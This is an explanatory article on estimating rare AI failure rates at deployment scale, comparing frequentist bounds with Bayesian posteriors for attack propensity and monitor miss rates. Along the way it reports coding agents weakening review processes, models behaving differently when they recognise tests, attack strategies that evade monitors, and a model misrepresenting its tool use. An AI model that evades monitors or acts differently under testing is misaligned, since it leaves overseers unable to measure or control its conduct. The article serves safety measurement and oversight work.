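# Bayesian and frequentist reporting of AI safety estimates at deployment scale

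## What is being estimated, and two ways to state the uncertainty

A deployment-scale estimate gives the expected number of failures, or the chance of at least one, over all the tasks an AI system will perform in use. Here, a failure is a harmful action that nobody catches at the time. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) might copy out a file of passwords while fixing an unrelated bug. Developers test a system on far fewer tasks than it will later perform, so a developer who sees no such failure in a few thousand tests still has to estimate the risk over the next million tasks. Frequentist methods express the uncertainty in terms of how often a procedure would give a correct answer if the whole test were repeated many times. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate and revise it using the test results.

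### Why a rate too small to see can still matter

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. Some tests are much larger. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in past user conversations. OpenAI says that even this method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate at which a million messages would contain about five instances. In the technical paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that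 happens once in 10 million.

Many kinds of misbehaviour are common enough to measure directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review process without the user's permission, in 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding transcripts. A modest test would detect behaviour this common, and a million sessions at the same rate would contain about 19,000 cases. Direct measurement becomes difficult when the expected number of failures in the whole test is well below one. The test will then most likely find no failures, whether the true rate is one in ten million or zero.

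One response is to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each test query to estimate the probability, however small, that the query produces the bad behaviour. They then fit a trend to the highest of these probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful, but a factor of ten is a large error when a release decision depends on the forecast. A deeper limit, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), is that no forecaster who looks only at common inputs can predict the result if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks and behaviour on common inputs carries little information about behaviour on the rare kind.

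### Attacks, and attacks that get past the monitor

AI developers distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses "propensities" for tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with a model's intended use or safety standards. A capability score is a poor substitute for measuring propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models under the kinds of pressure agents face in ordinary work, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity.

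Attack propensity is the share of tasks on which an AI system attempts a harmful action its operators would forbid. It depends on both the system and the mix of tasks, so it can change when the tasks change, even if the model stays the same.

Many developers also run a monitor, a person or program that reviews the system's actions and flags suspicious ones. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the monitor fails to flag, and a missed attack is an attack it does not flag. Write *a* for attack propensity and *m* for the miss rate. The rate of missed attacks per task is then

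p = a × m

If a system attacks on one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one attack in ten, a missed attack occurs on one task in 100,000. The multiplication does not assume independence, but *m* must be the miss rate for the attacks the system would really make. A miss rate measured on clumsier attacks will be too low.

The two factors are easy to mix up when the only evidence is a lack of serious alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps) over five months, and that no real conversation had triggered an alert at the highest severity level. This is consistent with either a very low attack propensity or a monitor that misses nearly everything serious. OpenAI added that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, which is some evidence about the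 miss rate, but only for misbehaviour that people can spot without the monitor.

### Expected count and the chance of any failure

Suppose a system will perform N tasks, each with the same rate p of missed attacks. The expected number of missed attacks is N × p. The chance of at least one, provided that the tasks are independent and one knows p, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single task passes without a missed attack. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that every task does, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not. For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the expected count, Np. An expected count of 3 gives a 95% chance of at least one event. This is why, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing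 at least one event in 100,000 samples. In the one-in-10-million case from Williams and colleagues, the expected count in a million simulated conversations is 0.1, so the chance of seeing even one failure is under 10%.

The table compares a test of 10,000 tasks with a deployment of 1,000,000, for rates that one pretends to know exactly.

| Rate per task | Chance of at least one in the test | Expected number in deployment | Chance of at least one in deployment |
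| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

When the expected number of failures is far below one, it almost equals the chance of any failure. At higher expected counts, the two numbers diverge. The last column shows near certainty whether the expected number of missed attacks is ten or a thousand, so the chance of any failure is a poor guide for harms an operator can absorb and repair, but it suits harms where a single instance is intolerable.

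Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues give each one its own failure probability p_i and write the chance of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ denotes a product. For a fixed list of n queries, using the average probability as p in the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^n can understate this chance but never overstate it, and the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small.

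Dependence between tasks matters far more. Suppose a system performs a million tasks with a failure rate of one in a million, and a shared trigger makes it fail on either all or none of the tasks in each block of 100. The expected number of failures is still 1, because expected counts add up whether or not the tasks are independent. But there are only 10,000 blocks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the chance of any failure falls from 63% with independent tasks to about 1%. When a block does fail, the system misses 100 attacks at once.

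### What a 95% confidence bound means

In practice, nobody knows the true rate p. An upper confidence bound is a limit that an analyst computes from the test data by a fixed rule. Whatever the true rate is, a 95% rule gives a limit at or above it in at least 95% of repeated tests. Exact binomial bounds come from one such rule, which uses the probability of each possible failure count. As Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, the true rate is an unknown constant, while the data, and therefore the limits, vary from one imagined repetition to the next.

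The 95% therefore describes how often the rule produces an interval containing the true value, not the probability that a particular computed interval contains it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule for estimating an average from two measurements: if the first is larger, report an interval containing every number; otherwise report an empty interval. The interval contains the true average half the time, so the rule is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it is right. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to a computed interval and answered "obviously in the negative". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,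 and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found the mistake widespread even among those with long experience.

The probability that a certified system is good depends on how many of the candidates were good to begin with, which the certification rule doesn't use. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate systems on 100,000 tasks each, and certifies "below 0.003%, with 95% confidence" for every system that shows no failure. Unknown to the developer, 900 of them fail at a rate of exactly 0.003% and the other 100 never fail. All 100 systems that never fail pass, and so do about 45 of the others, since each has a 5% chance of a clean test. The certificate is therefore correct for 69% of the roughly 145 certified systems. It would be correct for about 17% if only 10 of the 1,000 never failed, and for over 99% if 900 never failed. In all three cases the rule works as designed and wrongly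 certifies a bad system 5% of the time.

A second reason a 95% bound does not mean a 95% chance that the system is safe is that the failure rate it allows may be unsafe. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) asks when a developer may stop testing. The developer picks a tolerance ε for the chance that the next output shows a kind of failure not seen before and, separately, an error level α for the claim that this chance has fallen below ε. With ε at one in 1,000 and α at 5%, the claim is quite reliable but still allows up to about a thousand failures of unseen kinds in a million tasks. The paper's rule also lets the developer check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound is built for a fixed number of tests and loses its guarantee if the developer does this.

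### What a credible interval means

The share of harmless systems among the 1,000 candidates served as a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before one takes the data into account. The 69% is a posterior probability, which comes from the distribution after the data are taken into account. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by weighting the prior probability of each possible rate by how well that rate predicts the test results. A credible interval is a range that holds the true value with a stated probability, given the data, the model and the prior. Haußmann and colleagues describe how this reverses the frequentist approach. The data are now fixed, and the probability describes what the analyst does not know about the rate. A Bayesian can therefore say, "There is a 95% probability that the rate is below this limit."

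The Bayesian statement requires a prior. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that such a statement needs every assumption behind the confidence interval, plus further ones about how large the effect is likely to be. For a new AI system there is no set of 1,000 comparable candidates to count, so those further assumptions have to come from judgement, earlier models or convention. With enough data the choice of prior usually stops mattering, and Haußmann and colleagues show the two kinds of interval converging in an example with 10,000 observations and a true rate of 35%. A test for rare attacks may have just as many observations but no events, in which case the prior still has a considerable effect on the interval.

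Neither interval accounts for errors in the assumptions behind it. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) warns that a confidence interval may be narrow only because its background assumptions are faulty, and extends the warning to Bayesian intervals. Williams and colleagues encountered this problem with "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Before looking at measurements from real use, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, which an interval that allows only for sampling error does not cover.

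### Average or worst case is a separate choice

Choosing between frequentist and Bayesian methods is separate from choosing whether to report a cautious upper bound or an average, and all four combinations exist. People conflate "frequentist" with "pessimistic" because frequentists in this field often report the bound and Bayesians often report the average.

| | Central figure | Pessimistic figure |
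| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequentist | Observed rate: failures divided by tasks | Upper confidence bound |
| Bayesian | Average of the posterior | High percentile of the posterior, such as the 95th or 99th |

A simple estimate of the failure rate is the observed rate, K failures in N tasks, which is zero when a test finds no failures. Williams and colleagues needed to compare rates as ratios, which is impossible with zeros, so they used (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead. That formula is also the posterior mean under a standard prior, and neither it nor the observed rate is a pessimistic estimate.

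Estimates can also be pessimistic in different ways. An upper bound or a high percentile guards against an unlucky sample. A worst-case bound also sets every unmeasured quantity to its least favourable value, for instance by assuming that the system attacks on every task. A Bayesian counterpart is conservative Bayesian inference, which fixes only a few prior beliefs and reports the least favourable posterior consistent with them.

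A high percentile can even be below the average. An analyst might be 99% sure that a system never misses an attack, and give the remaining 1% to a miss rate of one in 10,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, that analyst expects one missed attack on average. The 95th percentile is zero missed attacks, and the 99.5th is about 100. The analyst puts the chance of at least one missed attack at about 1%. Someone who knows the rate is one in a million also expects one missed attack on average, but puts that chance at 63%. A reader who sees only one of these numbers, without its label, could conclude that the system is harmless or that it is almost certain to cause trouble.

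### Where the estimate goes, and an example to carry through

Usually the estimate has to support a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An objective may be a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which a developer may not deploy the system or must add safeguards. In the paper's illustration, risk becomes unacceptable at a probability of 10^-7 per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For a system that performs a million tasks a year, that is roughly one such event per ten trillion tasks. Comparing an estimate of missed attacks with this threshold also requires an estimate of how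 often a missed attack would lead to such an event.

The calculations that follow all use one invented example. A developer plans to deploy an AI system with a monitor, and has these data:

- The system performed 3,000 realistic test tasks and made no attack on any of them.
- Testers staged 200 attacks to try out the monitor, and the monitor missed 10.
- The planned deployment is 1,000,000 tasks.

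The 3,000 tasks provide evidence about attack propensity, and the 200 staged attacks provide evidence about the miss rate. The developer has never seen the system attack on its own, so nobody has observed how the monitor performs against such an attack.

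## Calculating a worst-case frequentist bound

### When a test finds no failures

The developer in the example saw no attack in 3,000 tasks. If the true attack rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks all pass is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. A clean test is therefore evidence against any rate that would have made a clean test very unlikely. At confidence level c (0.95 for a 95% bound), the upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had a chance of exactly 1 − c:

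(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, so p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If the true rate is above this bound, a clean test happens less than 5% of the time, so the rule is wrong less than 5% of the time.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small rates the 95% bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, gives the exact counts: 29 clean trials bound the rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01 and 2,995 below 0.001. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, because the bound becomes 4.6/n.

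For 3,000 clean tasks, the exact 95% bound on attack propensity is 0.0998%, or 998 attempted attacks in a million tasks. The bound assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as the deployment. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are 30 tasks with 100 variants each, and the system attacks on either all the variants of a task or none. Then there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

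### When some failures occur

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends this reasoning to a test with x failures. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have had a chance of 1 − c:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 1 − c

Each term is the chance of exactly k failures, and C(n, k) counts the ways to place k failures among n trials. When x = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the zero-failure formula. When x is above zero, there is usually no simple formula for p, but it is a percentile of a beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate with BETA.INV(c, x + 1, n − x).

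The monitor in the example missed 10 of 200 staged attacks, an observed miss rate of 5%. The 95% upper bound is 8.3%. If the true miss rate were 8.3%, testers would expect about 17 misses and would see ten or fewer only one time in twenty. For propensity, one attack in the 3,000 tasks would have raised the bound from 998 to about 1,580 attacks per million tasks, and two would have raised it to about 2,100.

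The value of a reported bound depends on whether it is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allots half of the permitted error to each end, so the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. For 60 trials with no violation, Srivastava reports a two-sided upper limit of 0.060, while the one-sided 95% bound is 0.049.

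Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound, the observed rate plus √(ln(1/(1 − c)) / 2n). Certifying a rate of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million clean trials with this bound, against 2,995 with the exact method. For the 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 2.2%, or about 22,000 attacks per million. It is this loose because the inequality covers any scores between 0 and 1, however widely they vary, and pass-or-fail results vary little when failures are rare. The inequality is useful for tests that produce graded scores, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a certification scheme on it.

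### Two answers for the same deployment

The developer can now bound the number of missed attacks in a million tasks, first assuming nothing about propensity. The system may have recognised the 3,000 tasks as tests and behaved accordingly, or it may attack only in circumstances that the tests lacked. To account for either possibility, the developer has to allow for an attack on every task, so the bound is 1,000,000 × 8.3%, or about 83,000 missed attacks.

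If the developer does trust the 3,000 tasks, both factors have a bound, and multiplying the two gives a bound on the rate of missed attacks. Two 95% bounds will not do, though. Each can be too low 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as much as 10%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to compute each at 97.5%, so that the two error chances add up to at most 5%, whether or not the two tests are independent. At 97.5%, the bound on propensity is 0.123% and the bound on the miss rate is 9.0%:

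1,000,000 × 0.00123 × 0.0900 ≈ 110 missed attacks

| Evidence used | Bound on propensity | Bound on miss rate | Missed attacks per million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged attacks only | 100% | 8.3% | 83,000 |
| Test tasks only | 0.0998% | 100% | 998 |
| Both | 0.123% | 9.0% | 110 |

The middle row excludes any benefit from the monitor. Comparing it with the last row shows that the monitor lowers the bound by a factor of nine. Trusting the propensity test lowers the bound by a factor of about 750.

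The figure of 83,000 assumes that the 200 staged attacks behave like independent trials and that the monitor misses the system's own attacks no more often than it misses staged ones. The second assumption can fail even if the staged attacks are realistic, because a human reviewer who knows that a batch contains attacks will probably look harder than one who has seen nothing suspicious for a month. Srivastava credits human oversight only when somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload.

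The figure of 110 depends on those assumptions and three more. The test tasks must match the deployment's mix of tasks, the system must be as likely to attack in deployment as in testing, and the people grading the 3,000 tasks must have been able to recognise an attack. The calculation doesn't test any of these. The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because a system that intended to attack would have a reason to behave differently during testing.

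Both numbers are bounds on the expected count. If the expected count were exactly 110 and the tasks were independent, the actual count would usually fall between 90 and 130.

### The worst of several attack strategies

A monitor may catch some kinds of attack more easily than others. Suppose the 200 staged attacks had used four strategies, with 50 attacks each, and the monitor had missed 1, 2, 2 and 5 attacks respectively. The pooled miss rate is still 5%, but it describes a system that uses the four strategies equally often. A system that always used the fourth strategy might get past the monitor 10% of the time.

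The cautious approach is to compute a separate 95% bound for each strategy and report the largest. For 5 misses in 50, that bound is 19.9%, which raises the 83,000 figure to about 199,000. Using 97.5% bounds throughout raises the 110 figure to about 270.

One might expect four bounds to need a correction, as the two in the product did. They don't, provided that the claim concerns only the worst strategy. One of the four has the highest true miss rate. Nobody knows which, but if the testers fixed the list in advance, it is the same one however the test turns out. The bound for that strategy is high enough at least 95% of the time, and the largest of the four bounds can never be below it. The largest bound also covers a system that mixes the strategies, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. (A claim that all four bounds hold at once would need the correction.)

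This reasoning fails if testers change a strategy after seeing which attacks got through, because the final version was not on the list and its results on the old test episodes are no longer a fair sample. A strategy fitted to particular episodes will look stronger than it is, while a count that includes early, less effective versions will make the final version look weaker. If the developer has adjusted the monitor on the same episodes, the monitor will look better than it is. Freezing both the strategy and the monitor, then running them on fresh episodes, avoids these errors. Even then, the measured miss rate depends on which attacks the testers tried.

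### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often add a second monitor and multiply the two miss rates. That is only correct if the monitors fail independently. Without independence, all that one can say is what the Fréchet bounds allow. For two safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

In Srivastava's example, two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time would fail together 2% of the time if their failures were independent. Without that assumption, they could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time.

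Suppose the developer adds a second monitor, which misses 10 of 200 staged attacks in its own test. Multiplying the two monitors' 97.5% bounds would cut the figure that assumes every task is an attack to about 8,100, but this is valid only if the monitors miss attacks independently. Without that assumption, the guaranteed figure is still the 83,000 from the first monitor alone. The developer also cannot use the lower of the two monitors' 95% bounds without a correction, because the lowest bound is wrong whenever the luckiest test result gives a bound that is too low. Using the largest of several bounds needs no correction.

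Experience with ordinary software suggests that independence is a bad default assumption. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to monitors, since an attack that one monitor misses is probably well hidden. Still, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that adding a second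 version gives some gain in reliability over a single version.

Assuming independence can understate the chance of failure by a factor of about a million. Butler and Finelli consider a system in which three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million executions. At one execution a second, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

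It is better to measure joint failure directly, by running both monitors on the same staged attacks and counting the attacks that both miss. If both monitors missed none of the same attacks out of 200, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate would be 1.5%, or about 15,000 missed attacks in a million. That is higher than the 8,100, but it doesn't assume that the monitors fail independently.

### Looking at the results more than once

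All of these bounds assume that the developer chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.001 and plans 2,995 tests, but one failure appears. Under the ordinary bound, the system would still pass with one failure in about 4,740 tests, so the developer continues to that number, and then to about 6,290 if a second failure appears. Each bound by itself has a 5% error rate, but a system whose true rate is exactly 0.001 now has three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing is about 9.4%. If the developer is willing to extend the test without limit, such a system is certain to pass eventually.

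A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of tests and the permitted number of failures in advance, or by dividing the 5% among a planned number of looks. A stopping rule like the one from Li and colleagues also works because it remains valid at every look. Srivastava also requires the developer to fix the acceptable rate before testing. Otherwise the developer can run whatever tests it can afford and then declare the resulting bound acceptable.

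Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a system can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired software except to run it for a long time without a failure. If the developer retrains the model after an attack, the earlier clean tasks belong to a different system, so the count of clean tasks starts again from zero.

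### Lower bounds without sampling error

Any of the bounds so far can be wrong if the sample is unlucky. Nazeri and colleagues remove that risk, but only for a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total leaves out any harmful answers the search has not found, so it cannot exceed the true probability, as long as the classifier that labels answers as harmful is right.

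To search efficiently, the method uses a pattern in the model's internal activations that tends to accompany harmful text. If the pattern tracks harmful text poorly, the bound is less useful but still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, for the ingredients of a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three listed chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so its lower bound on the probability of one was zero. With the same budget, the tree search proved a lower bound of about six in ten million at one setting of the model's randomness.

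Such a result can refute a claim of safety. For example, it would disprove a developer's promise that the rate for that prompt is below one in ten million. It cannot establish safety, because an upper bound of the same kind would have to account for almost all of the answers the model might give. It also doesn't measure how often users will send the prompt, so it gives no deployment-scale estimate by itself.

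### What testing alone cannot show

In 1993, two papers on safety-critical software argued that developers cannot test enough to establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^-9, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000.

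Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate as its programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults first, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

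These calculations give test times of years because they assume computers that handle many inputs a second and take about as long to test as to run. Butler and Finelli note that a system with few inputs and quick tests can be tested much sooner. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 16 days. AI developers can also save time by running many copies at once, but they still need the same number of tests. To bring the example's bound down from 110 missed attacks to one, the developer would need about 330,000 clean tasks, or about three million without credit for the monitor. That may be feasible for short tasks that a program can grade, but it is much harder for tasks that take an agent hours and need an expert to check. For the illustrative threshold of one catastrophe in ten trillion tasks, a direct demonstration would take thirty trillion clean tests.

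Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance about the failure rate, a period without failure gives only even odds of another as long. This observer would need to watch a system run for 10^9 hours without failure before concluding that it will probably run for another 10^9. After 3,000 tasks without an attack, the same observer would put the chance of getting through the next million without one at 0.3%.

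They also considered evidence from a developer's previous systems. If all n of them had met the requirement, an observer with no prior view would put the chance that the next one does at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, which is far below the confidence one wants about a catastrophe. They concluded that combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, though not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-7, a standard for safety-critical systems, recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Tail-estimation methods are claimed to reach lower rates, but only by assuming how the tail behaves.

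### Does the bound measure danger or testing effort?

Suppose two developers test their systems on the same 3,000 tasks. One system never attacks, and the other attacks on one task in 100,000. The second system has a 97% chance of making no attacks in the test, in which case both developers report a bound of 998 attacks per million. A third developer has a system as harmless as the first but a budget that covers only 300 tasks, and reports a bound of about 9,900. Ranking the three systems by these bounds would rank them only by how many tasks each developer could run.

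In one set of runs on Microsoft's Phi-4, Nazeri and colleagues reported an upper limit of 26.4% on the chance of a harmful answer at all five randomness settings. The proven lower bounds went from zero at the lowest setting to about 2 × 10^-14 at the highest. For Llama, the upper limit was around 4 or 5%. By the zero-failure formula, the Phi-4 limit corresponds to about 12 sampled answers and the lowest Llama limit to about 95. Both models had the same 1,000-token budget, so Llama got a lower limit because its answers were shorter and more of them fit.

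The objection holds when the bound is used for rankings or read as a forecast. As Srivastava puts it, "a bound is not a measurement." But the bound is meant to show which failure rates the tests have ruled out. If developers must show that their systems are safe, one who has run 300 tests has shown less than one who has run 3,000, and the bound should reflect that. The bound fails to distinguish only between rates too low for the test to detect. A system that attacks on one task in 100, for example, has practically no chance of completing 3,000 tasks without attacking.

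Bayesian estimates also depend on testing effort. Littlewood and Strigini, who preferred the Bayesian approach, found that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs. In one of their examples, a system is required to have an even chance of lasting 10^6 hours but is tested for only 10^3. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, an observer essentially has to believe it does before the test begins. An estimate far below the frequentist bound must therefore come from a source other than the tests, and whoever reports the estimate should be able to identify that source.

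The reply works for the 998 and, with its extra assumptions, for the 110, but it is much weaker for the 83,000. If the monitor's true miss rate is 5%, staging a million more attacks would only lower that figure to about 50,000. Most of the figure comes from assuming that the system attacks on every task, and more testing of the monitor won't change that assumption.

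## Calculating a Bayesian estimate from priors on attacks and monitoring

A Bayesian analyst chooses a prior for attack propensity instead of assuming that the system attacks on every task. The analyst chooses another prior for the miss rate, updates both with the test results and multiplies them. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but because the test found no attacks, the answer depends mostly on the prior for propensity.

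### Updating the two rates

Analysts usually describe an unknown rate p with a beta distribution, written Beta(r, s), which has a mean of r/(r + s). Its density is proportional to p^(r−1) × (1 − p)^(s−1). The probability of x events in n independent trials is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

Beta(r, s) prior + x events in n trials → Beta(r + x, s + n − x) posterior

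As D'Agostini explains in *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples*, the events add to one parameter and the non-events to the other. One can therefore think of r and s as the results of imaginary earlier trials.

Two priors are common defaults. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 1. Statisticians disagree about which is better. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) recounts that Geisser preferred the uniform prior on principle, while intervals from the Jeffreys prior tend to contain the true value at a rate closer to their stated level.

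With Jeffreys priors, the running example gives:

- **Attack propensity:** 0 attacks in 3,000 tasks lead to Beta(0.5, 3,000.5), with a mean of 0.5/3,001, or 167 attacks per million tasks.
- **Miss rate:** 10 misses in 200 staged attacks lead to Beta(10.5, 190.5), with a mean of 10.5/201, or 5.2%.

### From two posteriors to a number of missed attacks

If the two posteriors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, which gives 8.7 missed attacks in a million tasks. Percentiles don't multiply like this, so the analyst finds them by simulation. The program draws a propensity from the first posterior and a miss rate from the second, multiplies their product by a million, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The 95th percentile of the results is about 34. The median is just under 4, well below the mean, because a few high draws pull the mean up.

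These figures are far below the frequentist bound of 110, and a different prior can lower them much further. The table shows the change one step at a time. In the last row, the analyst gives a 50% prior probability to the system never attacking and applies the Jeffreys prior to the other 50%.

| Calculation | Missed attacks per million tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Product of two frequentist bounds | 110 |
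| Uniform priors, 95th percentile | 57 |
| Jeffreys priors, 95th percentile | 34 |
| Jeffreys priors, mean | 8.7 |
| Half the weight on "never attacks", mean | 0.09 |

The estimate drops from 110 to 57 because the frequentist product puts both rates at their 97.5% limits, while the simulation rarely draws such high values for both at once. Changing the prior from uniform to Jeffreys lowers it to 34, and reporting the mean instead of a high percentile lowers it to 8.7. The last step then lowers the estimate by a further factor of 98, more than all the other steps combined.

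The simulation assumes that the propensity and the miss rate are independent. That may be wrong, since a system might attack more often because it hides its attacks well. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. With these two posteriors, even the strongest possible link could not raise the mean above 12.4, and the choice of prior for the propensity matters far more.

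### What "never attacks" does to the estimate

If the system never attacks, a clean test is certain. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a clean test over n = 3,000 tasks, averaged over all the attack rates the prior allows, is about 1/√(πn), or 1.03%. The clean test therefore favours "never attacks" by 97 to 1, which raises an analyst's probability that the system never attacks from 50% to 99.0%. If the system does sometimes attack, which now has a probability of 1.02%, the expected number of missed attacks is still 8.7, so the overall expected number is 1.02% of 8.7, or 0.09.

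By itself, putting half the weight on "never" only halves the estimate. The rest of the reduction comes from the 97 to 1 ratio, which depends on what "never" is compared with. Here the alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which gives a 50% chance that the system attacks on more than half of its tasks and a 98% chance that it attacks on more than one task in 1,000. Few developers would expect such high rates from a system they were about to release. The ratio looks like strong evidence for "never" because the test refutes these rates.

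Suppose instead that the analyst still puts half the weight on "never" but believes that, if the system does attack, it attacks on one task in 10,000. Such a system has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without attacking. The clean test therefore raises the weight on "never" from 50% to only 57%, and the mean number of missed attacks is 2.2, about 25 times the earlier estimate of 0.09. A safety case or developer's risk report that relies on the earlier estimate has to show both the weight on "never" and the prior for a system that does attack.

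The same effect means that a vaguer prior can give a lower estimate. A uniform prior on propensity gives 17 missed attacks when used alone, double the Jeffreys estimate, but using it as the alternative to "never" lowers the estimate from 0.09 to 0.006. This is because it puts even more weight on high rates, so the clean test is stronger evidence against it.

Analysts can reasonably put some prior weight on the possibility that a failure will never occur. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) ask when a long series of successful trials can certify a product. Under an ordinary beta prior, such as the uniform prior, the chance that all future trials succeed goes to zero as their number grows, however many successes came before, which experimental scientists find absurd. If the prior instead puts half its weight on perfect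 success and spreads the rest evenly over the other success rates, the chance that no failure will ever occur is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures, or 99.97% after 3,000 clean tasks.

That reverses the conclusion without any new observations. Singpurwalla and Lai recommend one prior of this kind for an item that has already been vetted and had most of its flaws eliminated. A developer who wants to use that prior for an AI system has to argue that the system fits this description, and can't justify the choice by the more comfortable answer it gives.

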